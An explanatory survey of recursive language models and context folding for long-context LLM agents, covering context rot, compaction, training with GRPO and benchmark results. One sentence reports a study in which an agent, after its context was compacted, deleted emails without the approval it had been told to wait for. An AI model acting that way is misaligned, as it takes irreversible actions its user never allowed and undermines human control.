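# Recursive self-calls and context folding as learned memory management in language models

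## What problem do recursive self-calls and context folding solve?

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it uses long text less reliably than short text. Both limits most affect agents, which are language models that work through a task in many rounds of searching, reading files and running commands, because every round adds more text. Recursive self-calls and context folding work within these limits by having a model pass part of its task to a fresh or branched model call and keep only what that call returns. The main papers on the two designs are Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), *Recursive Language Models*, and Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*. Both groups also trained models to use their designs, so that the models could learn what to hand over and what to keep.

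### Tokens, the context window and the KV cache

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one step. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019. Current models accept up to a million, as Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Context Length*. For scale, the first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens and the source code of the Linux kernel is about 300 million, according to Sandlund (2026) in *Trained Agentic Context Management*.

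A model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it weighs the earlier tokens by a mechanism called attention. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that the model uses to score the token's relevance, and a value, a list of numbers that carries the token's contribution. The model converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives a formula for the share that goes to the passage holding the answer, which amounts to

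$$\text{share} = \frac{\exp(s_{\text{answer}})}{\exp(s_{\text{answer}}) + \sum_{k} \exp(s_k)}$$

Here $s_{\text{answer}}$ is the passage's score, and the sum runs over the scores $s_k$ of everything else in the context. Each new token adds a term to the denominator.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. In the standard design, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. If something in the middle of the text changes, the software can reuse the cache only up to that point and has to recompute everything after it.

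### Context rot

Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, even when the input fits comfortably in the window. The name for this, context rot, comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models that all became less reliable with longer inputs. How steep the fall is depends on how much of the input the answer depends on, and the benchmarks that recur in work on the two designs differ a good deal in this respect:

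- MRCR tests whether a model can find and reproduce one particular passage among several similar ones in a long text.
- BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can answer research questions by combining facts from several documents in a fixed collection.
- OOLONG tests whether a model can label the entries of a long list by meaning and then aggregate the labels, so that nearly every line affects the answer.
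- OOLONG-Pairs tests the same kind of labelling on questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries.
- SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software so that the project's tests pass. It is no longer a trusted measure of coding ability: OpenAI said so in February 2026, after an audit that found faulty tests and problems that models had already seen in training.

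Sandlund recently tested GPT-5.4, which has a window of one million tokens, on documents of increasing length from two test suites. On RULER, which consists largely of finding planted facts, the model scored 0.954 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. On a version of OOLONG, its score fell from 0.718 to 0.479 over the same range. With only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, each score has a standard error of up to 0.09, so the overall drop is more reliable than the changes between intermediate lengths.

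Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the work grows with the length of the input. Finding one fact takes the same amount of reasoning however long the document is. In OOLONG, the work grows in proportion to the length, and in OOLONG-Pairs it grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 has a context window of 272,000 tokens, but it scored 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs with inputs of only 32,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues found a related pattern in 6,550 questions about long documents, where accuracy dropped sharply with length if the evidence was scattered but stayed fairly stable if it was close together.

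The content of the added text also matters, perhaps more than its amount. Liu hid one statement giving a "secret code" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. Random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence barely reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the surrounding text consisted of statements in the same format, some giving a different code for the same item. The formula above fits this result, since unrelated text gets low scores and near-copies get high ones. But Liu measured attention without intervening on it, and the retrieval experiments covered only models of up to three billion parameters.

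Context rot in simple retrieval may be disappearing in the largest models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives MRCR scores with eight similar passages. When inputs grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens to as many as a million, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.5% to 73.8%, while Astra's fell from 100% to 96.3%. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), padding GPT-5.5's prompt with unrelated puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, lowered its score on a puzzle test from 44.2 to 42.0, a difference within the noise. Neither result shows whether context rot is also disappearing in aggregation. GPT-5.4's OOLONG score fell by a third even though its retrieval scores were also flat.

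### Why an agent's history grows, and what compaction loses

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that controls the model's input and runs its tools. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its reference. The harness first sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

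Nothing leaves the history in this loop. An agent that opens a 20,000-token file to find one line keeps the rest of the file in its history at every later step, which costs money, uses memory and often reduces accuracy. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs on some current agent benchmarks average several hundred thousand tokens each.

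Suppose an agent with a context window of 100,000 tokens has to search a server log of one million tokens to find out why a service failed. It reads the log in portions, and its window is nearly full before it has finished the first tenth. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Most coding agents do this when the window is 90 to 95 percent full.

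Suppose the first tenth of the log contains one disk warning from machine 14 among thousands of routine lines. The summary omits it, which is reasonable because nothing yet connects machine 14 with the failure. In the eighth tenth, the agent reads that the failure began on machine 14. By then, the warning is no longer in the agent's active context, the text available to the running call, and the summary doesn't indicate that there was one.

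*KVMem* (2026) attributes such losses to compaction selecting what to keep before the later questions and tool results are known. A summary is much shorter than the history it replaces, so different histories must sometimes produce the same summary. If a later question has different answers for two such histories, no model can get both right from the summary alone. A longer summary makes this rarer but takes up space that compaction was meant to free.

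Tirmazi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They show that the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is the same size as the shortest message in a standard communication problem, where one party holds the data, the other holds the question, and only the first may send anything. They also put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure made for such questions, did far better at the same size. Such a list is about the hardest text to summarise, so the test is little evidence about ordinary work, but it does show that the service failed even when it knew the kind of question in advance.

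An agent could summarise its full history each time instead of building on earlier summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues put this at $13 and about 26 minutes per query with Claude Fable 5, for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. Deployed agents therefore summarise the previous summary along with whatever came after it, so any omission carries forward into later summaries.

The damage from compaction varies in practice. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and saw no measurable change in task scores for two models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the fact that an agent's progress is saved in files, which it can reread.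 Rules that exist only in the conversation have no such backup, and on one benchmark the first summary dropped about a third of them. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was instructed not to act until told. It obeyed before compaction but deleted emails without approval afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, and in Codex it has begun to let Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows.

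### Two responses

A recursive language model, or RLM, keeps the log out of the active context from the start. The harness stores the log as a variable in a REPL, an interactive programming session in which the model runs code and variables persist between steps. The root, the call that holds the original task, receives the question and a few facts about the log, such as its length. It can write code that cuts the log into twenty slices and starts a child call on each, with the instruction to list every warning by machine and time. Each slice fits easily in the child's window, and the child's answer goes into another variable. When machine 14 turns out to matter, the root can search for it in the stored answers or in the original log, which is still intact.

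In context folding, the agent reads the log with its ordinary tools but opens a branch for each portion. The branch fills with log lines and ends with a return message of a few sentences. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps the message. After twenty branches, the main thread holds twenty short messages. One of them may still have left out the disk warning, in which case the agent has to open another branch and look again. Sun and colleagues argue that folding is better than compaction because compaction cuts wherever the window fills, while a branch closes when its subtask is done and its details are no longer needed. The disk warning is an exception, because the agent still needs it after the branch closes. Folding also requires the log to be in a file or behind a tool, since a prompt longer than the window would not fit in the main thread.

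### Earlier work

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, to summarise sections of books and then summarise the summaries. The procedure fixed the order of the calls in advance. MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues (2023), adapted the way operating systems manage memory, and the model itself issued function calls to move information between its window and an outside store. THREAD, by Philip Schroeder and colleagues (2024), let a model decide as it worked when to start further calls on parts of a problem. Context folding followed in October 2025. Zhang presented RLMs in a blog post the same month and in a paper in December 2025, which was revised in May 2026.

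### The reinforcement learning behind the training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The policy is the model regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, given what it can see. It is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The trajectory is the record of one attempt,

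$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $a_i$ is the model's output at step $i$, including any tool call, and $o_i$ is what the tool returned. An ordinary agent chooses $a_i$ with the question and all earlier steps in view. Folding changes what is in view.

The reward $R$ is a score for the attempt. Sun and colleagues start from an outcome reward, which is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The advantage measures how much better or worse the attempt did than expected. Training makes the attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

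What one should have expected is the awkward part, and some methods train a second model just to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares them with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Sun and colleagues used groups of eight attempts. If two attempts in a group succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Sun and colleagues left out coding tasks that a baseline agent had solved in all eight trial runs.

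In this basic form, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in an attempt. A successful attempt may contain a useless branch, and a failed one may contain nine good return messages and one that left out the disk warning. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve the reward or the blame, and with an outcome reward alone, GRPO cannot separate them within a single attempt.

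## How does a recursive language model handle a prompt too long to read at once?

Zhang and colleagues built the RLM as a harness around existing models, and it works without special training. A user sends in text of any length and gets text back, so from the outside it looks like any other language model. It differs in where the harness puts the user's text.

### The loop, step by step

Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper:

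1. The harness starts a Python REPL and stores the whole prompt in it as a variable.
2. It adds a function to the REPL that sends any piece of text to a model and returns the model's answer.
3. It gives the root a short description of the prompt: its length, its opening characters and how to get at the rest. The description stays the same size however long the prompt is.
4. The root writes some code, and the REPL runs it. The code can search the prompt, cut it up, call a model on the pieces and store the results in new variables.
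5. The harness adds the code to the root's history, along with a short description of whatever the code printed, such as its length and first few lines.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the code sets a variable called Final. The harness returns the value of that variable as the answer.

Step 5 keeps the root's window from filling up quickly. The root receives only the beginning of a long printout, and it has to write more code or pass the text to a child to use the rest. Its history still grows, so if each round adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token window has room for at most 136 rounds. But any one round can start thousands of calls, so the root's window doesn't limit how much text the calls can process in total.

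The version that Zhang and colleagues tested differs from step 6 in one way. The root can name a variable that holds the answer, but it can also write out the answer itself.

### The server log again

Suppose the prompt is the million-token server log from the previous section, and the root has to find out why a service failed. (*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to call copies of themselves, gives the same task as a practical reason to care about long inputs.) The root prints the first few lines, sees that each has a time, a machine and a message, and writes this:

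```python
lines = context.splitlines()
size = len(lines) // 50 + 1
notes = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), size):
    part = "\n".join(lines[i:i + size])
    notes.append(llm_query(
        "In at most 40 tokens, list the warnings "
        "by machine and time:\n" + part))
print("\n".join(notes))
```

Here `context` is the variable that holds the log, and `llm_query` is the function that calls a model. The code cuts the log into 50 slices of about 20,000 tokens and calls a child model on each. Each child returns 40 tokens, so the results total 50 × 40 = 2,000 tokens. The root can read all of them, or it can search `notes` for the word "disk" and print only the matches.

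Cutting up the log also saves computation. Attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, so 50 texts of 20,000 tokens need about a fiftieth as much of it as one text of a million tokens. But providers usually charge by the token, so the user's bill doesn't fall in the same way.

An RLM can often answer without reading most of its prompt. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival from 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The root guessed which festivals and dishes might be involved and searched the documents for those words. It found a promising passage, called a child on that document, and made two more calls to check the answer. The run cost $0.079. This approach depended on good guesses, because the root would have skipped any document that contained none of its keywords.

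### Why a similar-looking agent does worse

Zhang and colleagues contrast their design with Algorithm 2, which represents the usual way of building an agent. Algorithm 2 can also run code, search and call a second model, but they identify three flaws in it.

The harness in Algorithm 2 puts the prompt directly into the model's context. A million-token log doesn't fit in GPT-5's window, so the agent has to compact the log before it can start.

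The agent also writes its final answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the window allows. Few tasks reach this limit, but OOLONG-Pairs can, because its questions ask for every pair of users that meets some condition. In one run, 131 users qualified, which makes 8,515 pairs and an answer longer than the input. An RLM can use a loop to build such a list in a variable, then return the variable as its answer.

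Finally, code in Algorithm 2 cannot call a model. Calling a model is a separate action, and the agent has to write out each call in full, which is practical for a few calls but not for thousands. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important flaw, and they make a similar criticism of earlier delegation designs, including context folding.

### Scores and costs

For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the child. The tests were the two OOLONG tests, BrowseComp-Plus, and CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. The table gives scores out of 100 from the May 2026 version of their paper, with the average cost per task in brackets where they report one.

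| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with subcalls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
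| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

GPT-5 on its own scored badly on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus partly because many inputs exceeded its context window. The OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs did fit, so those two benchmarks are a better test of whether an RLM reads more accurately. The rise from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions. The rise from 44.0 to 56.0 on OOLONG is less certain, because it amounts to about six tasks out of 50 and each score has a standard error of up to seven points.

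CodeAct with subcalls is an agent that can call a model from its code, as an RLM can, but its harness loads the whole prompt into the agent's context. It scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, about half the RLM's score, and did no better than GPT-5 alone on OOLONG. This suggests that subcalls help much less when the model also has the whole text in its context.

OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, can also keep the text out of its context. With the documents in a file, it scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, against 91.3 for the RLM. That is a difference of four questions out of 150, and the difference on CodeQA was one out of 50, so the two designs performed about equally on both. The RLM was clearly better only on OOLONG-Pairs. There are no cost figures for OpenCode, so we can't tell which was cheaper.

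In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) combined the two approaches by making each child a full coding agent with its own files and tools. With GPT-5, their system scored 81.36% on 199 tasks from the synthetic part of OOLONG, compared with a published score of 71.75% for Codex.

The comparison with compaction has a weakness. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries for GPT-5. They found little difference between the two models on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but they don't report the same check for the other benchmarks.

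A few runs in which the root struggled to find an answer were very expensive and raised the average cost. The median RLM run still cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the mean. Runs could also be slow, because the harness ran child calls one at a time.

### Mathematics and other long reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested RLMs on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems whose many steps depend on each other. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 overall by itself and 50.6 as an RLM. The gain came mostly from chess, where the score rose from 36.6 to 93.0, and logic, from 53.6 to 86.7. Scores fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science.

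Detailed hints fixed much of this. The root was instructed to have a child list the subproblems, send all the reasoning to children and check each answer before using it. With these hints, the RLM scored 65.6 overall and 32.0 in mathematics. But similar hints raised GPT-5.2's own mathematics score to 37.0 without a REPL or children, so the improvement in mathematics can't be attributed to the calls. The same hints made GPT-5.2 worse on the other subjects, and its overall score dropped to 28.6. Zhang and colleagues say that without something like a REPL to keep the subproblems apart, the model got confused on the more programmatic tasks.

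Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, reported a similar problem with its own version of the RLM in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* (2026). GPT-5-mini did worse on difficult mathematics problems as an RLM than as an ordinary model with a Python tool, even though it could have worked in exactly the same way. It also did worse on web research unless the prompt told it to split the question and give the parts to child models. Prime Intellect concludes that models use the design poorly until they are trained to use it. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the experiments didn't test any models with such training.

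### Later tests by other groups

In the Apple study *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reran the RLM with the same pair of models. It scored 59.5 on CodeQA, 86.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 53.0 on OOLONG. All three scores are a little below the original ones, but close enough to broadly confirm them.

They also found that the result depends a good deal on which program the root writes. Their own method runs the RLM eight times on the same question and keeps the runs that agree with the most common answer. It then picks one of these using a score that favours short runs in which the model reported high confidence at each step. This raised results on OOLONG from 53.0 to 65.5 and on CodeQA from 59.5 to 68.9, without changing the models.

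The two groups disagree about inputs that fit in the window. Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 on their tests once inputs passed about 16,000 tokens, but Alizadeh and colleagues found that RLMs often did worse than the underlying model when the input fit in its window.

The newest test suggests that both can be right, depending on the task. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses on four new tasks and a set of OOLONG questions, all short enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to read directly. One of the harnesses is mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that works with files and a command line.

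| GPT-5.6 Sol with | Average of four new tasks | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 60.0% ($0.82) | 64% ($0.69) |
| RLM | 53.5% ($4.30) | 78% ($3.70) |
| mini-swe-agent | 68.0% ($0.82) | 86% ($0.22) |

The RLM again scored higher than direct reading on OOLONG but lower on the new tasks, and it cost about five times as much on both. The simple coding agent scored higher than the RLM on both and cost much less.

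One of the tasks helps to explain why. It asks for the 15 memos, out of 700, that contradict facts established in other memos. The RLM found the exact set in 92% of cases, compared with 44% for direct reading, but each case cost $7.23. With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the facts into a table once and wrote a script to check every claim against it. This found the exact set in every case, at $0.58 each.

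In another task, the model gets 200 programs, many of them near-copies, and must find the pairs that behave identically. The RLM had its children work out what each program was for, then grouped the programs by purpose. The groups were full of near-copies, and the RLM had already used much of its effort before it had to compare them. It scored 2% at $7.86 per case, while GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the programs directly, scored 44% at $0.78.

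Weaker models gained more. GLM-5.3 went from 9.5% to 27.0% with the RLM, but both coding agents raised it more, to 38.0% and 42.5%. These results don't apply to prompts longer than the context window, which a model can't read directly. But they undermine the claim of comparable cost, at least for newer models on inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

### More than one level of calls

All the RLM results so far use recursion depth 1 or the default settings of the systems involved. At depth 1, a child is a plain model call with no REPL of its own. At depth 2, the root gets a second function that starts a child RLM, which can make further calls. The depth is a maximum, so the root can still make plain calls.

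*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a formal model of recursive calls, that a fixed depth adds no more power than summarising within a single context does. This is a theoretical reason to want recursion without a fixed depth limit, but it gives no reason to expect three levels to do better than one, because three levels are also a fixed depth.

Zhang and colleagues tried all three depths with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model:

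| | GPT-5, depth 1 | 2 | 3 | Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs and made little difference on the other benchmarks. The cost of an OOLONG-Pairs task rose only from $0.33 to $0.39. Qwen3-Coder did much worse on OOLONG with deeper recursion but much better on BrowseComp-Plus.

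Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder wrote faulty code much more often than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer, and a child that writes its own code can fail too. This explanation is plausible for OOLONG, but it can't explain why scores on BrowseComp-Plus improved by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues counted the errors only in runs at depth 1, so the link with depth is an inference.

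*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) independently tested depth 2 with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered DeepSeek's score from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi's from 60.0 to 55.0. Kimi by itself scored 86.6, on inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens. On a simple task that required finding one planted fact, DeepSeek scored 100 by itself, 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2.

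Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", but the scores are weak evidence for this. Each comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the OOLONG losses amount to one or two questions. Formatting problems also distort the scores. DeepSeek scored 0.0 on OOLONG by itself because it wrapped correct answers in long explanations that the scoring program rejected, and some failures at depth 2 had the same cause. The evidence that recursion slows models down is stronger. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the planted fact by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

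In one failure, DeepSeek at depth 2 was given a question about the "magic numbers" in a text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training instead of those in the text. In the logged question, "magic numbers" was followed by the odd phrase "for unknown", which may have contributed to the error.

### Does an RLM summarise?

Prime Intellect claims that an RLM "never actually summarizes context" and so avoids the information loss that comes with summaries. This is true of the prompt, because the harness keeps the original in a variable until the end of the task. An agent that relies on compaction alone can't go back to the original.

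The root can still end up reading summaries instead of the original text. In the log example, each child condenses 20,000 tokens into a 40-token summary. The system prompt that Zhang and colleagues give the root includes an example in which the code splits a document at its headings, has a child summarise each section and answers the question from the summaries. Prime Intellect tells the root, in its instructions for web research, that its children will return "concise summaries". In that set-up only the children can open web pages, so the root doesn't have the original text in a variable. If a summary leaves something out, the root has to send another child to look for it.

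The root also misses text when the harness truncates printed output. Prime Intellect's version shows the root 8,192 characters per round by default. Fifty notes of 40 tokens come to roughly 8,000 characters, so if the children wrote slightly more than requested, the notes covering the end of the log would be cut off. They would still be in the variable, but the root would have to detect the cut and print the rest.

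The root can use the original prompt to recover a detail that a child left out if another child's note points to it. Suppose a child that read one of the early slices left out the disk warning on machine 14, and another child reports that the failure began there. The root can then search the log for machine 14 and find the warning. But if no note mentions machine 14, nothing prompts the root to search for it. Errors in the children's work can go unnoticed for the same reason. When a child miscounts the entries with a certain label, nothing in the number it returns shows that the count is wrong. In the test with 200 programs, one program counted the values above a target and another also counted those equal to it. A short description of purpose can easily be the same for both, so a root that groups programs by such descriptions will miss the difference.

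A model can fail to use a result even after storing it in a variable. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder used recursive calls to label the entries, worked out the pairs in code and stored the finished list. It tried to return the list, but the harness didn't accept the attempt. It then checked the list, started again with new calls and repeated the procedure five times. When the harness required an answer, the model wrote out an incorrect one itself instead of returning the stored list.

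## How does a context-folding agent branch and fold?

Unlike an RLM, a context-folding agent reads long text into its active context, and the harness removes the text once the agent has finished with it. Sun and colleagues implemented this with two tools, which the agent calls like any other, and a rule that determines which earlier steps stay in the model's context.

### Branch and return

The agent opens a branch by calling `branch(description, prompt)`. The description is a label of three to five words, and the prompt sets out the subtask and any critical information to preserve. The tool returns a stock message that the branch exists, and the same model then works on the subtask.

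The agent closes the branch by calling `return(message)`. The message describes the outcome and replaces the branch's steps in the main thread. The tool sets no length limit, so the agent decides how much detail to include.

The rule that removes the steps is the context manager, written $\mathcal{F}$. At step $i$, the agent sees the question $q$ and the folded history $\mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})$ instead of the full history $\tau_{<i}$, so the probability of a whole trajectory is

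$$p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})\big)$$

Sun and colleagues illustrate $\mathcal{F}$ with a history of ten steps and two branches. The table applies their pattern to the server log from the earlier sections.

| Step | Model's output $a_i$ | Result $o_i$ | What remains after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the log files | File names and sizes | $a_1$ and $o_1$ |
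| 2 | Opens a branch to read part 1 | Confirmation | $a_2$ |
| 3 | Reads part 1 | Log lines | Nothing |
| 4 | Returns "One disk warning, machine 14" | The same message | $o_4$ |
| 5 | Opens a branch to read part 2 | Confirmation | $a_5$ |
| 6 | Reads the first half of part 2 | Log lines | Nothing |
| 7 | Reads the second half | Log lines | Nothing |
| 8 | Returns "Failure began on machine 14" | The same message | $o_8$ |
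| 9 | Checks the disk on machine 14 | Disk report | $a_9$ and $o_9$ |
| 10 | Saves a report on the cause | Confirmation | $a_{10}$ and $o_{10}$ |

The full history has twenty entries. The folded one has ten:

$$(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4, a_5, o_8, a_9, o_9, a_{10}, o_{10})$$

When a branch closes, only the call that opened it and the message it returned stay in the context. An open branch stays in full, so when the model chooses $a_7$, its context contains $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4, a_5, o_5, a_6$ and $o_6$, but not the log lines from the first branch.

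The agent has to open a branch before it does the work. If it reads a 20,000-token file in the main thread and only one line turns out to matter, the rest of the file stays in the context, because $\mathcal{F}$ removes only what comes between a branch call and its return.

### What a branch inherits

A branch starts with the whole main thread in its context, including the question, the plan so far and earlier return messages, while a child in an RLM starts with only the text that the root's code passes to it. In the log example, the second branch can therefore look for machine 14 without a reminder in its prompt, whereas the root of an RLM would have to include that reminder in the child's instructions.

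A branch inherits the main thread's text, which takes up part of its context window. Sun and colleagues gave their agent a window of 32,768 tokens, so a main thread of 10,000 tokens leaves less than 23,000 for the next branch. They allowed up to ten branches and put the theoretical maximum at 10 × 32,768 = 327,680 tokens per task. The agent can read less new text than that, because the total counts the main thread again in every branch.

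Inheriting the main thread's context also reduces the compute a branch needs. The KV cache already covers the main thread, so the software doesn't have to process that text again when a branch opens. When the branch returns, the software rolls the cache back to the point where the branch began. Suppose the main thread has 5,000 tokens, the branch adds 20,000 and the return message has 200. The software keeps the cache entries for the 5,000 tokens, discards those for the 20,000 and processes the 200-token message again. It can't reuse the message's original entries because they depended on the branch's contents.

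Compaction usually takes more computation than folding. In the baseline from *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), the harness summarises older history but keeps the ten most recent events word for word. The software then has to process those events again because the text before them has changed. Devoto and colleagues also tried reusing the old cache entries as an approximation. With one open model, this cut the computation for reading the input by 4 to 15% per request, with no measurable change in accuracy. Folding doesn't need this approximation because a branch is always the last thing in the context when it closes.

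### One branch at a time

In Sun and colleagues' design, the agent alternates between two states. In the planning state, it works in the main thread, breaks down the task and decides when to branch. Sun and colleagues discourage heavy tool use in this state, but the agent can still search or open files. In the execution state, it works on the assigned subtask inside a branch.

The agent can't open a branch within a branch. Sun and colleagues disabled this to keep the structure simple, and they leave folds within folds to future work. An RLM at recursion depth 1 has a similar limit, but its child only answers a single call, while a branch can use the agent's tools over many steps.

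The main thread also waits while a branch runs. To test whether this matters, Sun and colleagues trained a second agent that could run several branches at once. It answered 61.33% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for the trained single-branch agent, a difference of one question out of 150. The parallel agent ran about 2.3 branches at a time and read 110 pages, compared with 80 for the single-branch agent.

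Sun and colleagues suggest that the questions are best answered by following one lead at a time. This suits sequential branches, because a branch can use the return messages of earlier branches but not those of branches running alongside it. Reading twenty parts of a log is better suited to parallel work. Sun and colleagues name WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, as a more promising test of parallel branching.

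### Scores before training

Sun and colleagues first tested the design without reinforcement learning on Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters. They compared the folding agent with an agent that summarises its history whenever the window fills, up to ten times, and with plain agents that keep their full history. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved and its average number of tool calls.

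| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls | SWE-bench Verified | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32K | 0.286 | 3.8 | 0.436 | 25.8 |
| Summarising | 32K | 0.386 | 17.4 | 0.488 | 77.0 |
| Folding | 32K | 0.420 | 12.9 | 0.492 | 72.8 |
| Plain | 327K | 0.478 | 10.8 | 0.552 | 49.5 |

The plain 32K agent did badly on BrowseComp-Plus at least partly because it ran out of context. By default, a search returns the first 512 tokens of each of ten documents, or 5,120 tokens, so six searches nearly fill its window. Opening a page can add another 4,096 tokens. The folding agent made more than three times as many tool calls and answered about 20 more questions correctly.

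The summarising agent is the fairer comparison because it had the same room to continue as the folding agent. With an untrained model, folding beat summarising by about five questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and two tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, and both differences are small enough to be noise. The folding agent used fewer tool calls than the summarising agent, but the plain agent with the larger context window scored higher than either.

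The prompt affected the score much more than any of these designs did. With the default BrowseComp-Plus prompt, Seed-OSS-36B scored about 0.08. Sun and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that tells the agent to turn the question into a checklist, make up to 50 tool calls on difficult questions and check important facts against two sources. This raised the score to 0.478.

The gap between folding and summarising widened with training. In 2025, Sun and colleagues claimed that the trained agent matched or outperformed plain agents with ten times its active context. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, claims only that the agent matches the baselines.

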